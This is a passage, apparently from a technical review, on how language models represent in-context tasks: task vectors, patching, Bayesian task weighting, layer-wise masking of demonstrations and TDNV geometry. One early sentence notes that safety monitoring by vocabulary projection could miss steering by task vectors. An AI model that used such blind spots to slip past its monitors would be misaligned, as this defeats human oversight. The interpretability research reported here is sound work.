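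Nadaf also projected the hidden states of unsteered models at every layer to see whether the correct answer was ever among the top ten tokens. In 10 of the 72 combinations of model and task, steering worked but the answer was not readable at any layer. The reverse was true in only 3. For capitals in Llama's base version, steering reached 88% accuracy, while the answer was readable in at most 5.6% of cases. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the projection had to show the answer's first token immediately.

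In five of the 10 cases, a small neural network trained on the hidden states could find the answer that projection had missed. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, readability rose from 8% to 91%. As a control, Nadaf trained a second network on shuffled answers to check that the first wasn't just guessing common ones. This was important for the object-colour task, where a network can get the right colour into its top ten guesses over 80% of the time without using the input.

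When a task vector is projected onto the vocabulary, a word like "English" is a useful hint about the vector, which patching can then test. But a vector can work even if no such word appears, and Nadaf concludes that safety monitoring based on vocabulary projection could miss this kind of steering.

### Several tasks in one vector

A label suits a prompt that demonstrates a single task, but Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, wrote prompts that demonstrate several. One prompt mixed additions answered in digits, English words, French words and Spanish words, with 20 demonstrations of each in random order. For the query "91 + 83 →", Llama 3 70B gave the most likely form of the answer a probability of 52% and each of the other three 11–22%.

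They tested four such mixtures on GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 72B. In every mixture, each model typically gave noticeable probability to the correct answers of at least two tasks. The probabilities often differed from the tasks' equal shares of the prompt. GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the capital when equal numbers of demonstrations gave a country's capital, its continent and its name in uppercase. When the prompt mixed first-letter and last-letter tasks, none of the models gave the last letter more than a tiny probability.

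Text from the internet contains plenty of mixed lists, so the models might have learned this behaviour from similar prompts. To check, Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch to copy one character from an eight-character string, with the character's position staying the same throughout each prompt. They then gave it a prompt in which half the demonstrations copied the second character and half copied the sixth. The model split its probability about evenly between the two answers, even though its training included no mixed prompts.

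The hidden states of Llama 3 8B show a similar blend. Xiong and colleagues extracted task vectors from prompts for translating numbers into French, German or Italian, and from prompts that mixed these languages. They plotted the vectors along the two axes that best separate the groups. Vectors from prompts with two languages lay roughly on the line between the vectors for each language alone, and their position depended on the proportions. Prompts with equal shares of all three languages gave vectors near the middle.

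A patching experiment tested whether a blend is enough to produce both answers. With $V_1$ and $V_2$ as the task vectors for two tasks, they patched in the weighted average

$$\lambda V_1 + (1-\lambda) V_2$$

and varied $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The model did give probability to both answers. But it also gave more probability to irrelevant outputs than it did with a mixed prompt, and the shares of the two answers followed $\lambda$ less closely. Averaging two vectors therefore reproduces only part of what a mixed prompt does.

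The blend affects only the start of the answer. Once the model has produced one token, it tends to continue with a single task. Xiong and colleagues call this generation collapse. Among Qwen 1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones generally ranked more of the correct answers near the top and matched the proportions in the prompt more closely.

Attention could create such a blend just by averaging what the last arrow receives from each demonstration. Xiong and colleagues suggest a more probabilistic picture, which they describe as an oversimplification:

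$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) \approx \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{output} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\; P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

If the model estimates how probable each task is given the prompt and weights the tasks' answers accordingly, the hidden state should contain those probabilities.

### A weighting of candidate tasks

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) tested this idea in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They trained their own small transformers, which let them choose the tasks and calculate the correct probabilities exactly. One model was given sequences of rolls from loaded dice and had to work out which die was in use. Another was given sequences from Markov chains, in which each token depends only on the one before it, and a third was given pairs of numbers from noisy linear equations. In the main experiments, each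 model learned three tasks.

They describe the hidden state at position $t$ as a sum of three parts:

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_{k} \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

The first part, $\mu_t$, is the average hidden state at that position across all tasks. The middle part is a weighted sum of the task vectors $\theta_k$, with nonnegative weights $\beta_{t,k}$ that sum to one. The last part, $\nu_{s_t}$, depends only on the current token. A task vector here is the average hidden state for a task after a long context, minus the average over all tasks, so it is only one component of the hidden state that Hendel and colleagues call a task vector.

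Yan and colleagues' main claim is that the weights approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each task given everything in the context so far. In a made-up example, dice A, B and C roll a six with probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and each die is equally likely to be the one in use. The first three rolls are two sixes and then another number.

| Die | Probability of these rolls | Posterior |
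|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 0.05 |

Dividing each probability by their total, 0.197, gives the posterior. Suppose the hidden state has only three numbers, and the task vectors are (2, 0, 0) for A, (−1, 2, 0) for B and (−1, −2, 0) for C. Let the average hidden state be (5, 3, 1), and let the part for the current token, "not a six", be (0, 0, 2). If the weights equal the posterior, the hidden state is

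$$(5,3,1) + 0.63\,(2,0,0) + 0.32\,(-1,2,0) + 0.05\,(-1,-2,0) + (0,0,2) = (5.89,\ 3.54,\ 3)$$

We can also work backwards from the hidden state to the weights. Subtracting the average leaves (0.89, 0.54, 2). The third number doesn't affect the weights, because all three task vectors are zero there. Only the weights 0.63, 0.32 and 0.05 add up to one and produce the other two numbers. Yan and colleagues recover the weights from real hidden states in much the same way, by finding the combination of task vectors that fits best.

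Later layers can turn these weights into a prediction. The probability that the next roll is a six is 0.63 × 0.5 + 0.32 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.42. A model that picked the most likely die would predict 0.5. With more rolls, the weight concentrates on one die. After 40 rolls with 20 sixes, A would have a weight of 0.97, and the hidden state would be very close to A's task vector.

In the trained models, the recovered weights closely followed the calculated posterior as the context grew. In one layer of the Markov-chain model, they explained 98% of the variation in the posterior on new data, compared with 16% for random vectors of the same length. Yan and colleagues obtained nearly the same task vectors without using their own labels, by grouping the hidden states automatically after accounting for the current token. The sum fits less well in the last layers of the Markov-chain and regression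 models, where the hidden state is closer to a prediction of the next token.

### Changing the weights

The weights could match the posterior as a by-product of some other computation. To test whether the model uses them, Yan and colleagues replaced the weights in the hidden state with random ones and left everything outside the space of the task vectors unchanged. If the model uses the weights, its output should move to the mixture of the three tasks' predictions given by the new weights.

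The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the output and that mixture fell from 0.23 to 0.06 on Markov chains and from 0.11 to 0.03 on dice. The typical error on the equations, whose outputs are numbers, fell from 2.8 to 1.1.

Several controls on Markov chains tested whether the exact mixture matters. Steering towards only the most likely task, instead of the mixture, left a divergence of 0.09. Swapping two of the task vectors raised it to 0.14, and assigning all three to the wrong tasks raised it to 0.20, almost as high as with no intervention. These swaps use the same space, so the effect depends on which vector stands for which task. In these small models, the mixture weights control the prediction.

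### Tasks outside the training set

Weighting familiar tasks can't fully explain how models learn tasks they have never seen. A six-sided die has five probabilities that can vary independently, but three task vectors that sum to zero span only a plane, so the points on that plane can't represent every possible die. Yan and colleagues prove more generally that a model must use directions outside the space of its task vectors to predict a wide enough range of new tasks accurately.

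Yan and colleagues looked for those directions by changing the training data. Three main tasks made up 90% of the sequences, and a varying number of rare tasks shared the other 10%. With few rare tasks, the models treated new tasks as blends of tasks from training. With up to 1,024 rare tasks, the models had too little data on each one to memorize it, and they began to predict from running statistics, such as how often each token had followed the current one. In every run where the researchers could keep the amount of data per rare task constant, the Markov-chain model continued to rely on memorized tasks.

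The two methods use almost perpendicular parts of the hidden state. In the Markov-chain model, suppressing the task-vector part removed all of the model's gain from context on the main tasks, but only 13% of the gain on new tasks. Suppressing the other part removed almost 100% of the gain on new tasks and 2% on the main ones. Suppressing random directions removed about 3%.

Near-orthogonality alone is weak evidence, because two random directions in a 128-dimensional space are almost perpendicular anyway. But early in training, the part that mattered for new tasks overlapped the task vectors five to nine times as much as expected by chance. The overlap fell to chance level as the model learned to handle new tasks.

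This distinction makes patching results harder to interpret. Hendel and colleagues copy the whole hidden state, which would include both parts, so a successful patch doesn't show whether the model recognized a task it knew from training or worked out a new one from the demonstrations.

Some contexts don't produce a summary of either kind. Yan and colleagues trained another model on sequences in which a balanced string of brackets, such as "(()())", was scattered among random tokens. The next bracket can depend on all the earlier ones. The number of brackets still open, a natural summary, left 58–84% of the variation in the hidden states unexplained, while the full sequence of earlier brackets left only about 3%. The model had stored the history itself, so the average hidden state for a task would miss most of what the model was using. The framework did hold for Markov chains that depend on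 as many as the last ten tokens, once the analysis accounted for all of those tokens.

### Evidence from pretrained models

Yan and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 12 pretrained models from seven families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 12 word tasks, such as antonyms and English-to-French translation, with 20 demonstrations per prompt. In every model, the task vectors explained the most variation in the middle layers, 41–71% of the way through the model.

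Across five of the tasks, the largest weight belonged to the right task in 18–32% of cases after one demonstration, close to the 20% expected by chance. After four demonstrations, the figure was at least 97%, and at the query it was 100% in all 12 models. This includes Llama 3 8B, whose median accuracy on the 12 tasks was only 8%. That score is low enough to suggest a problem with the scoring, but a hidden state can identify a task that the model doesn't then perform correctly.

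Unusual tasks, such as giving a translation spelled backwards, mostly fell outside the space of the task vectors, except in Gemma 3 4B. In that model, the task vectors explained 41% of the variation for unusual tasks, but they also explained 38% for ordinary prose with no task in it. Its hidden states seem to share a large common component whatever the prompt is about.

A test with personas followed the weights over a longer context. The prompts listed statements by one of three characters, a psychopath, someone interested in science or an agreeable person, and ended with "Another statement about myself:". At layer 6 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the weight on the psychopath rose as the number of psychopathic statements grew:

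| Statements | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the psychopath | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The middle of this curve is more informative than its ends. With no statements, the method sets all three weights to one third. The vector for each persona comes from prompts with 128 statements, so a new prompt of the same length should produce a vector near it, as long as the choice of statements makes little difference. Between the ends, the weight on the psychopath rises more slowly than a Bayesian calculation would suggest. If each statement were just twice as likely to come from the psychopath as from either of the others, the posterior would exceed 0.99 after eight statements, but the observed weight was only 0.60 after 16.

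Mixed prompts raise the same difficulty. Yan and colleagues combined statements from the psychopath and the science enthusiast in prompts of 32, and the weight on the psychopath rose almost in a straight line with the share of psychopathic statements (a correlation of 0.985). If the model assumed a single speaker, a posterior would change much more sharply. With each statement again favouring its persona by two to one, 24 statements from one persona and 8 from the other would favour the first by 65,536 to 1. The straight line is closer to a simple average of the statements, though a posterior could also produce it if the model considers speakers who combine both personas. The small GPT-2 model that Xiong and colleagues trained also matched the proportions in mixed prompts, although each of its training prompts had contained only one task.

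Yan and colleagues call the persona result qualitative evidence, because nobody knows the correct posterior for a pretrained model. All their evidence from pretrained models is also observational, since they measured the weights in these models but did not change them to see whether the output changed too. In the closest causal test in a pretrained model, Xiong and colleagues patched a weighted average of task vectors into Llama 3 8B. They showed that a blend of task vectors can produce a blend of answers, but they didn't test whether the model sets the proportions by Bayesian inference.

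## From which layer on can the model ignore the examples?

Patching shows that one hidden state can replace the demonstrations, but it doesn't show at which layer a model stops needing them in an ordinary few-shot run. To find out, Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) left the demonstrations in the prompt and blocked all attention to them from a chosen layer upward. If the model still performs the task, the layers below must already have passed on the information it needed from them.

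Their main task was translating whole sentences between English and French. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a reference. Most prompts had five demonstrations with the separators "Q:" and "A:". Sia and colleagues avoided the labels "English:" and "French:" because these alone made the stronger models translate.

### Masking from one layer upward

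To block attention to a token, they add a mask term $m$ to its attention score:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + m(j, u)\right), \qquad m(j,u)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x_j \notin u\\ -\infty & \text{if } x_j \in u\end{cases}$$

$q_i$ is the query vector of token $i$, $k_j$ is the key vector of token $j$, $d_k$ is the dimension of these vectors, and $u$ is the set of tokens to mask. A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero, so the remaining tokens share all the attention. For example, if a head gives one demonstration token a score of 2 and two query tokens scores of 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 without the mask, and 0, 0.73 and 0.27 with it.

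Suppose the mask starts at layer 14 of a 32-layer model. In layers 1 to 13, the tokens of the new English sentence and the final "A:" can attend to the demonstrations as usual. From layer 14 on, they can attend only to themselves and each other. The model predicts the first French word at the final "A:" and adds it to the text. This word, too, can attend to the demonstrations only in layers 1 to 13. The model repeats the process until the translation is complete.

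The average score over the test sentences is one point on a curve, and starting the mask one layer higher gives the next point. A mask that starts at layer 1 hides the demonstrations completely.

### Three phases

Scores stay close to zero when the mask starts anywhere in the early layers. They rise steeply as the starting layer moves through the middle of the model, with jumps of over 20 BLEU points. They then level off, and the model gains little or nothing from further access to the demonstrations. Sia and colleagues call the start of this plateau the task recognition point.

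An extended version, *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* (NeurIPS 2024), adds Llama 3.1. The table combines the approximate plateau layers from both versions.

| Model | Direction | Layers in the model | Start of plateau | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Both | 32 | 25 | 78% |
| BLOOM 3B | Both | 30 | 15–20 | 50–67% |
| LLaMA 7B | Into French | 32 | 18 | 56% |
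| LLaMA 7B | Into English | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Into French | 32 | 16 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Into English | 32 | 13 | 41% |

For LLaMA 7B, the first version also gives an overall range of layers 13–15, which fits translation into English better than into French. The plateau begins at about the same layer in the instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA and Llama 3.1.

Sia and colleagues think translation into English plateaus earlier because English dominates the training data. They have no firm explanation for the differences between models. GPT-Neo and BLOOM are about the same size, yet GPT-Neo needs the demonstrations until a later layer. Its training data was about 98% English, while BLOOM's creators chose texts in 46 languages, which may explain the difference.

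Changing the number of demonstrations affected GPT-Neo's and BLOOM's scores in the middle layers, but not where the plateau began. If the models needed a certain amount of evidence to recognize the task, more demonstrations should have moved the plateau to an earlier layer. Where the plateau begins seems to depend more on how the layers pass information along.

### The source sentence stays necessary for longer

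To test whether the plateau marks the point where the model no longer needs to attend to any of its input, Sia and colleagues also masked the source sentence, leaving only the translation so far visible. The models needed to attend to the source sentence up to a much higher layer. GPT-Neo and LLaMA never came close to their normal English-to-French scores, whichever layer the mask started at.

So the model can do without the demonstrations while it still needs the sentence it is translating, as expected if it first recognizes the task and then executes it. The layers in this control aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the control used "English:" and "French:" as separators. The smaller models can't translate from a prompt with "Q:" and "A:" and no demonstrations.

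In its later layers, Llama 3.1 stopped needing the source sentence too. When Sia and colleagues masked only that sentence, scores rose at later layers and more slowly than when they masked the demonstrations, and often levelled off only a few layers before the end. This effect was much weaker in GPT-Neo and BLOOM.

The gap between the two plateaus may exist partly because the model needs different words from the source sentence as it writes, while the task in the demonstrations, translating into French, stays the same throughout.

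### Removing attention from one layer

Sia and colleagues also removed all attention from a single layer and left the others intact, so that layer's MLP worked directly on the output of the layer below. In LLaMA 7B, English-to-French scores dipped when they removed attention from any of layers 15 to 18, where the first experiment had produced its large gains. GPT-Neo's scores fell much more, at around layers 10 to 15. Scores stayed close to normal when the affected layer was 15 or later in GPT-Neo, 20 or later in LLaMA, and 26 or later in BLOOM.

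GPT-Neo can therefore lose the attention in any one layer from 15 upward, even though it needs access to the demonstrations until about layer 25. Both results make sense if several of these layers can supply the same information. Removing the attention in one layer then does little harm, but masking the demonstrations from layer 15 upward blocks access to them in all of these layers.

A drop in this experiment doesn't prove that the layer reads the demonstrations, because the model also loses access to the source sentence there. Sample outputs from GPT-Neo show two different errors, both of which lower the BLEU score. The prompts had an instruction but no demonstrations, and one source sentence was about how birds still look like dinosaurs. Without attention in layer 10 or 11, GPT-Neo copied the English sentence, so it had apparently lost the task. Without attention in layer 13, it wrote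 "Mais il y a beaucoup de choses que je ne comprends pas" ("But there are many things I don't understand"), which kept the target language but lost most of the content.

The average score can also hide complete failures on individual sentences. When BLOOM had no demonstrations and lost attention in a middle layer, it failed to translate 40–50% of the test sentences, scoring below 5 BLEU on each. The steep part of the main curves may contain a similar mixture of successes and failures.

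Fine-tuning gave related results. Sia and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights to one layer of Llama 3.1 at a time and trained them on 400 or 800 sentence pairs, without instructions. Training worked best in the early to middle layers, before the plateau. For translation into English with 400 pairs, the useful layers were roughly 10 to 15. This evidence is indirect, because changing an early layer can affect every layer above it, whatever those layers normally do.

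### What an instruction adds

Some of the prompts began with an instruction such as "Translate English to French". GPT-Neo and BLOOM scored almost zero with an instruction but no demonstrations. When Sia and colleagues masked the instruction together with the demonstrations, the curves looked much like those for prompts without an instruction. But when they masked only the demonstrations and left the instruction visible at every layer, the two models reached their normal scores with the mask starting at an earlier layer.

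The model therefore needs to process the demonstrations only partially if it can combine the result with the instruction. The instruction comes first in the prompt, so its hidden states can't contain information about the demonstrations. Whatever the lower layers extracted from the demonstrations must already have reached the tokens after them.

### A possible saving in computation

If the upper layers don't need the demonstrations, the model can stop processing them there. Sia and colleagues estimate the saving as

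$$\frac{n-r}{n} \times \frac{k}{k+1}$$

where $n$ is the number of layers, $r$ is the layer from which masking no longer hurts, and $k$ is the number of demonstrations. The second factor is the demonstrations' approximate share of the text, counting the query and its translation as one more pair.

For LLaMA 7B with $r = 14$ and five demonstrations, the formula gives a saving of $18/32 \times 5/6$, or about 47%, which the paper reports as 45%. Layer 14 matches the plateau for translation into English. Translation into French plateaus at layer 18, where the saving would be only 36%.

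These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in timed runs. The model also has to keep the demonstrations available in the lower layers, because it attends to them there for every new word. With a task vector, it doesn't need to keep them.

### Many tokens may hold the task

The plateau proves that the model can translate without its upper layers reading the demonstrations. In a normal run, those layers may still read them without any benefit. The plateau also doesn't prove that a single vector contains the task.

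Under the mask, the model can still attend to all the tokens of the source sentence, the separators around it and the translation so far. Each of these tokens could attend to the demonstrations in the lower layers. With a source sentence of 20 tokens, the information about the task could be spread over more than 20 hidden states, whereas Hendel and colleagues patched only one.

Once the model has written a few French words, those words also prompt it to continue in French. The first word is therefore a stricter test of whether the model has recognized the task than the BLEU score of the whole sentence.

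Low scores are harder to interpret, because the mask may do more than hide the task. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes attention heads in newer models that put their unused attention on the first token of the prompt. In a prompt without an instruction, that token may be part of the masked demonstrations. These heads would then have to attend to other tokens, which could disrupt the translation even if the model had recognized the task. A visible instruction might prevent this, which could partly explain why it helps. Masking an equally long stretch of irrelevant text would show how large the disruption is.

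Plateaus also occur with information other than tasks. *What's in the Image?* (2024) applies the same kind of mask to the image tokens of a model that describes pictures. Blocking attention to them from layer 40 upward barely affected the results. So a plateau shows that later tokens have absorbed the necessary information from earlier ones, whether or not that information is a task.

### Other tasks and newer models

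The conference version extends the masking experiment to writing code. StarCoder2, a family of code models, showed the same pattern as in translation, with the recognition point at layer 19 in the 3-billion-parameter model and at layers 20–23 in the 7-billion one. Llama 2, which is poor at this task, improved only gradually as the mask moved to higher layers. Sia and colleagues conclude that scores rise sharply only on tasks that a model performs well. However, masking the demonstrations can't lower a model's score much if it is already low, so a flat curve from such a model is weak evidence that it recognizes the task gradually.

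No one appears to have independently repeated the layer-by-layer masking of demonstrations on newer models, or tried it on the single-word tasks that Hendel and colleagues used. The closest studies use other methods. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, gave Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 translation prompts with the same neutral separators, but patched attention heads instead of masking the demonstrations. They found that choosing the target language and preserving the meaning depend on mostly separate heads. A good BLEU score requires both, so the plateau may combine two kinds of information that arrive at different layers.

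*When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) blocks attention to demonstrations at every layer at once in two models that process audio. Blocking attention to the labels reduced classification accuracy to almost zero. This shows that the models need the labels, but it doesn't show up to which layer they need them.

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave Llama 3.2 3B demonstrations of one task and, at a single layer, replaced the hidden states of all the output tokens with states from another task. In 94% of cases, doing this at layer 8 of 28 made the model write words in uppercase instead of repeating them. The effect fell sharply by layer 12 and had almost disappeared by layer 16, or 57% of the way through the model. All later layers had access to the replaced states, so by then the model no longer took the task from those tokens. This depth is close to the plateau in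 Llama 3.1, but the evidence is limited because the method switched the task in at least half of the cases for only 7 of the 56 task pairs.

Cheng and Zhang also found that replacing one hidden state never switched the task, and concluded that the task is spread over many tokens. But they replaced the hidden state at either the last token of the final demonstration or the first token of the query. Hendel and colleagues replaced the one at the last separator token, so the two results don't contradict each other.

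Tasks with invented labels are the clearest exception to an early plateau. Gao and Gao showed models sentences labelled with words such as "foo" and "bar", so the models could learn which label belonged to which kind of sentence only from the demonstrations. In Llama 3.2 3B, they replaced the sentence in one demonstration with one of the other kind, then patched the resulting information at the label tokens into the original run. Patching either layers 7–13 or layers 14–20 reproduced about two thirds of the change in the answer, while patching the last seven layers reproduced less than a fifth.

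Qwen 3 4B read the labels later. When Gao and Gao swapped the two labels throughout the prompt, 86% of the effect came from what layers 21–29 of 36 read from the label tokens. A mask starting halfway through the model, where Llama 3.1 reaches its plateau for translation into French, would stop all of these layers from reading the labels and probably ruin the answer.

The model uses the demonstrations differently in the two tasks. In translation, it has already learned the French words and needs the demonstrations only to determine that it should use them. With invented labels, the answer itself is in the demonstrations, and a later layer has to retrieve it once the model has determined what kind of sentence the query is. The blocking test by Wang and colleagues suggests that this retrieval depends on earlier processing at the label words, because performance dropped significantly when they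 blocked attention into those words in the early layers.

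## How do the hidden states change from layer to layer?

Patching and masking both disturb the model. *From Compression to Expansion* (Jiang, Dong et al., 2025) instead records the hidden state of the last separator token after every layer, without intervening. If a layer holds a summary of the task, this state should depend on the task and hardly at all on the examples used to demonstrate it. For instance, "Apple → Red, Lime → Green" and "Coal → Black, Snow → White" should produce nearly the same vector at the last arrow.

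### Spread within a task and distance between tasks

For each task $t$ and layer $\ell$, Jiang and colleagues average the hidden states from $N$ prompts to get a mean $\bar h_t^{(\ell)}$. They then measure how far the individual states lie from it:

$$\text{var}_t^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\| h_{i,t}^{(\ell)} - \bar h_t^{(\ell)} \big\|^2$$

Their main measure, task-distance normalized variance (TDNV), compares this spread with the distance between the means of different tasks:

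$$\text{TDNV}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{t}\sum_{t' \neq t} \frac{\text{var}_t^{(\ell)} + \text{var}_{t'}^{(\ell)}}{2\,\big\|\bar h_t^{(\ell)} - \bar h_{t'}^{(\ell)}\big\|^2}$$

A low value means that prompts for the same task give similar states and prompts for different tasks give different ones. Doubling the length of every vector in a layer doesn't change the value, so layers can be compared even when their vectors differ in length.

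In a made-up example, each hidden state has two numbers and each task has two prompts. At a middle layer, the next-letter prompts give (1, 0) and (3, 0), with mean (2, 0) and variance 1. The uppercase prompts give (5, 3) and (5, 5), with mean (5, 4) and variance 1. The squared distance between the means is 3² + 4² = 25, so the fraction is (1 + 1) / (2 × 25) = 0.04. The formula counts each pair of tasks in both orders, so the TDNV is 0.08. The table adds invented values for an early and a late layer.

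| Layer | Variance, next letter | Variance, uppercase | Squared distance between means | TDNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.00 |
| Middle | 1 | 1 | 25 | 0.08 |
| Late | 9 | 9 | 36 | 0.50 |

The two means are farthest apart in the late layer, but the TDNV there is six times as high as in the middle layer because the spread within each task has grown even more. A rising TDNV therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the tasks are moving closer together.

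The measure comes from work on image classifiers. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) used the same fraction for classes of images in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, but averaged it over pairs of classes instead of summing it. They proved that when the fraction is small enough, a classifier that picks the nearest class mean makes few errors. For two classes, their general bound on the error rate is roughly 16 times the fraction, so it guarantees nothing once the fraction exceeds about 0.06.

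### Compression, then expansion

Jiang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Deepseek-coder 7B, which they chose because it is good at symbolic tasks. In five tasks, the model receives a letter and must return the same letter, its uppercase form, the next letter, the previous letter or the letter two places later. In five others, it receives a list and must return the first item, the last item, either of these in uppercase, or the list's length. Each task had 100 prompts with 15 demonstrations each.

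The TDNV fell through the early layers, reached a minimum in the middle and rose again towards the output. The curve had the same U shape in Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J and Mamba. Jiang and colleagues call the fall compression and the rise expansion, but the conference version, *From Compression to Expression*, calls the rise "expression".

The rise is the unusual part of the curve. Jiang and colleagues point out that in image classifiers, the classes become steadily more compact with depth. An image classifier's answer is the class itself, but a language model has to output the answer, "d", rather than the task, "next letter", so its last layers have little need for a compact vector of the task.

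To connect the curve with what the model can do at each depth, they measured two kinds of accuracy. Task-vector accuracy is the result of Hendel and colleagues' patching experiment at that layer. Early-exit accuracy is the share of prompts for which the output layer, applied directly to the intermediate hidden state, ranks the correct answer first:

$$\text{Acc}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{(\ell)} = y_i\big]$$

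Here $\hat y_i^{(\ell)}$ is the most probable token when the hidden state at layer $\ell$ is projected onto the vocabulary, and $y_i$ is the right answer. The measure scores the projection by comparing the two.

While the TDNV fell, task-vector accuracy rose and early-exit accuracy stayed low. Around the layer where the TDNV was lowest, task-vector accuracy began to fall and early-exit accuracy climbed quickly. So in a next-letter prompt ending in "c →", the middle-layer state at the last arrow can make the model give the next letter for a different query, but the answer "d" can't yet be read from it. Several layers later, "d" can be read from the state, but the state works less well as a task vector.

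Hendel and colleagues' layer sweep left open why late patches do worse. The early-exit curve supports the explanation that late states have already shifted towards the answer to their own query. But late patches also leave fewer layers to process the new query, and we can't tell from the curve how much that contributes.

Because the two curves match, an experimenter can run each prompt once, record all the layers and choose the one with the lowest TDNV, instead of patching at every layer and comparing the results. Da Silva and colleagues found that success with task vectors depends heavily on the choice of layer, so a way to choose it with less computation would help. The chosen layer still needs a patching test, because the curve has a lowest point even in a model where no layer yields a working task vector.

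Saliency scores for prompts with three demonstrations showed a similar order. In layers 1–14, information flowed mainly within the demonstrations. In layers 15 and 16, it flowed towards the last token. From layer 17 on, the strongest connections were between the query and the last token. Wang, Li and colleagues had found much the same order when GPT2-XL classified text.

### What the clusters could contain

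These measurements all change at about the same depth, but this correlation doesn't show that compact states cause the model to perform the task. The clusters could also reflect something simpler than the task.

In the letter tasks, only the demonstrations changed and the query stayed fixed, so differences between queries could not have produced the clusters. But a fixed query also gives each task a single correct answer. When the query is "c", for example, the answer is "d" for next letter and "C" for uppercase. A tight cluster might therefore represent a tentative answer instead of a task. Low early-exit accuracy in the compression layers is evidence against this, but it isn't conclusive, because Nadaf found answers in hidden states where projection had missed them. The patching results are better evidence, because a vector that held only "d" would be useless for another query.

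The fixed query also complicates Jiang and colleagues' explanation for the second half of the curve, which attributes the expansion to later layers combining the task with the query. When queries differ, this should spread the states of one task apart, since each query has its own answer. But when every prompt for a task calls for the same letter, the extra spread must come from the demonstrations. They may affect how much probability the model gives the correct letter, or which wrong letters get the rest.

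Another possibility is that prompts cluster by the characters they contain. Demonstrations for list length have digits in their outputs, and those for the uppercase tasks have capitals. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that classifiers could perfectly distinguish prompts for three types of reasoning from a model's hidden states at 80% of its depth. But the format of the prompts explained the entire separation, and interventions showed no functional link to the model's reasoning. The next-letter and previous-letter tasks allow a stricter comparison, because both use only lowercase letters. The TDNV adds up all pairs of tasks, though, so it doesn't show how well the model separated these two.

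Experiments on natural text support the timing of the later stage. According to *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025), early layers make the hidden states of queries with different labels easier to separate, and later layers turn these states towards the output vectors of the label words. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) repeated the analysis on film reviews, news articles and questions. A linear classifier separated the labels best in the early-to-middle layers, while the hidden states' similarity to the correct label's output vector increased only in the final layers. Both papers group queries by label within one task, so they provide little evidence on whether the model compresses the task itself.

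Results from newer models seem at first to contradict the expansion. In *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) studied the final layer of eight models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen families. They split sentences into two classes along a direction in the model's hidden states, then gave the model labelled examples. For the splits that the models learned well, the states within each class moved closer together over hundreds of examples. Across all conditions, accuracy was higher where the classes had a smaller radius (a correlation of −0.78) and varied along fewer dimensions (−0.87).

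Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues find that clusters tighten in the same layer where Jiang and colleagues find them loose. The results differ because the first team groups prompts by answer, while the second team's measure, the TDNV, groups them by task. Once a hidden state mainly encodes the answer, it can be close to other states with the same answer and far from other states of the same task.

### Training, size and a model without attention

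The U-shape develops during training. Jiang and colleagues tracked it across saved checkpoints of Amber, a 6.7-billion-parameter model. With random weights, the TDNV was the same at every layer. As training progressed, the U appeared and deepened.

Larger models also compressed more. Among Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, the larger ones had a lower minimum TDNV and performed better, both with demonstrations and with a task vector. The largest of these has less than a sixth as many parameters as the smallest model Hendel and colleagues tested, so the trend may not continue among models of current size.

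The U-shape also appears in Mamba, a state-space model that has no attention. Each Mamba layer keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it at every token without accessing earlier tokens. In a transformer, everything the last arrow receives from the demonstrations comes through attention heads. If the U-shape occurred only in transformers, it could be a side effect of how these heads select and average information. Its appearance in Mamba means that a network can develop the same sequence of stages even if it moves information differently.

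Mamba's fixed-size memory doesn't explain why the hidden states of prompts for the same task are most alike halfway through the layers. The memory forces Mamba to condense the demonstrations because it can't access them again, but this limit applies from token to token, in every layer.

Middle layers might also compress any text, whether or not it demonstrates a task. *Layer by Layer* (2025) examines this compression in transformers and state-space models, using measures like entropy, which is low when a prompt's token states vary in only a few directions. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) reports that such measures change sharply in Pythia's middle layers but remain more stable in Mamba's, so general compression is a less likely explanation for Mamba's U. Low entropy is also a poor sign of useful content. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds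 that hidden states near the low point capture the meaning of a text poorly and depend heavily on its exact words.

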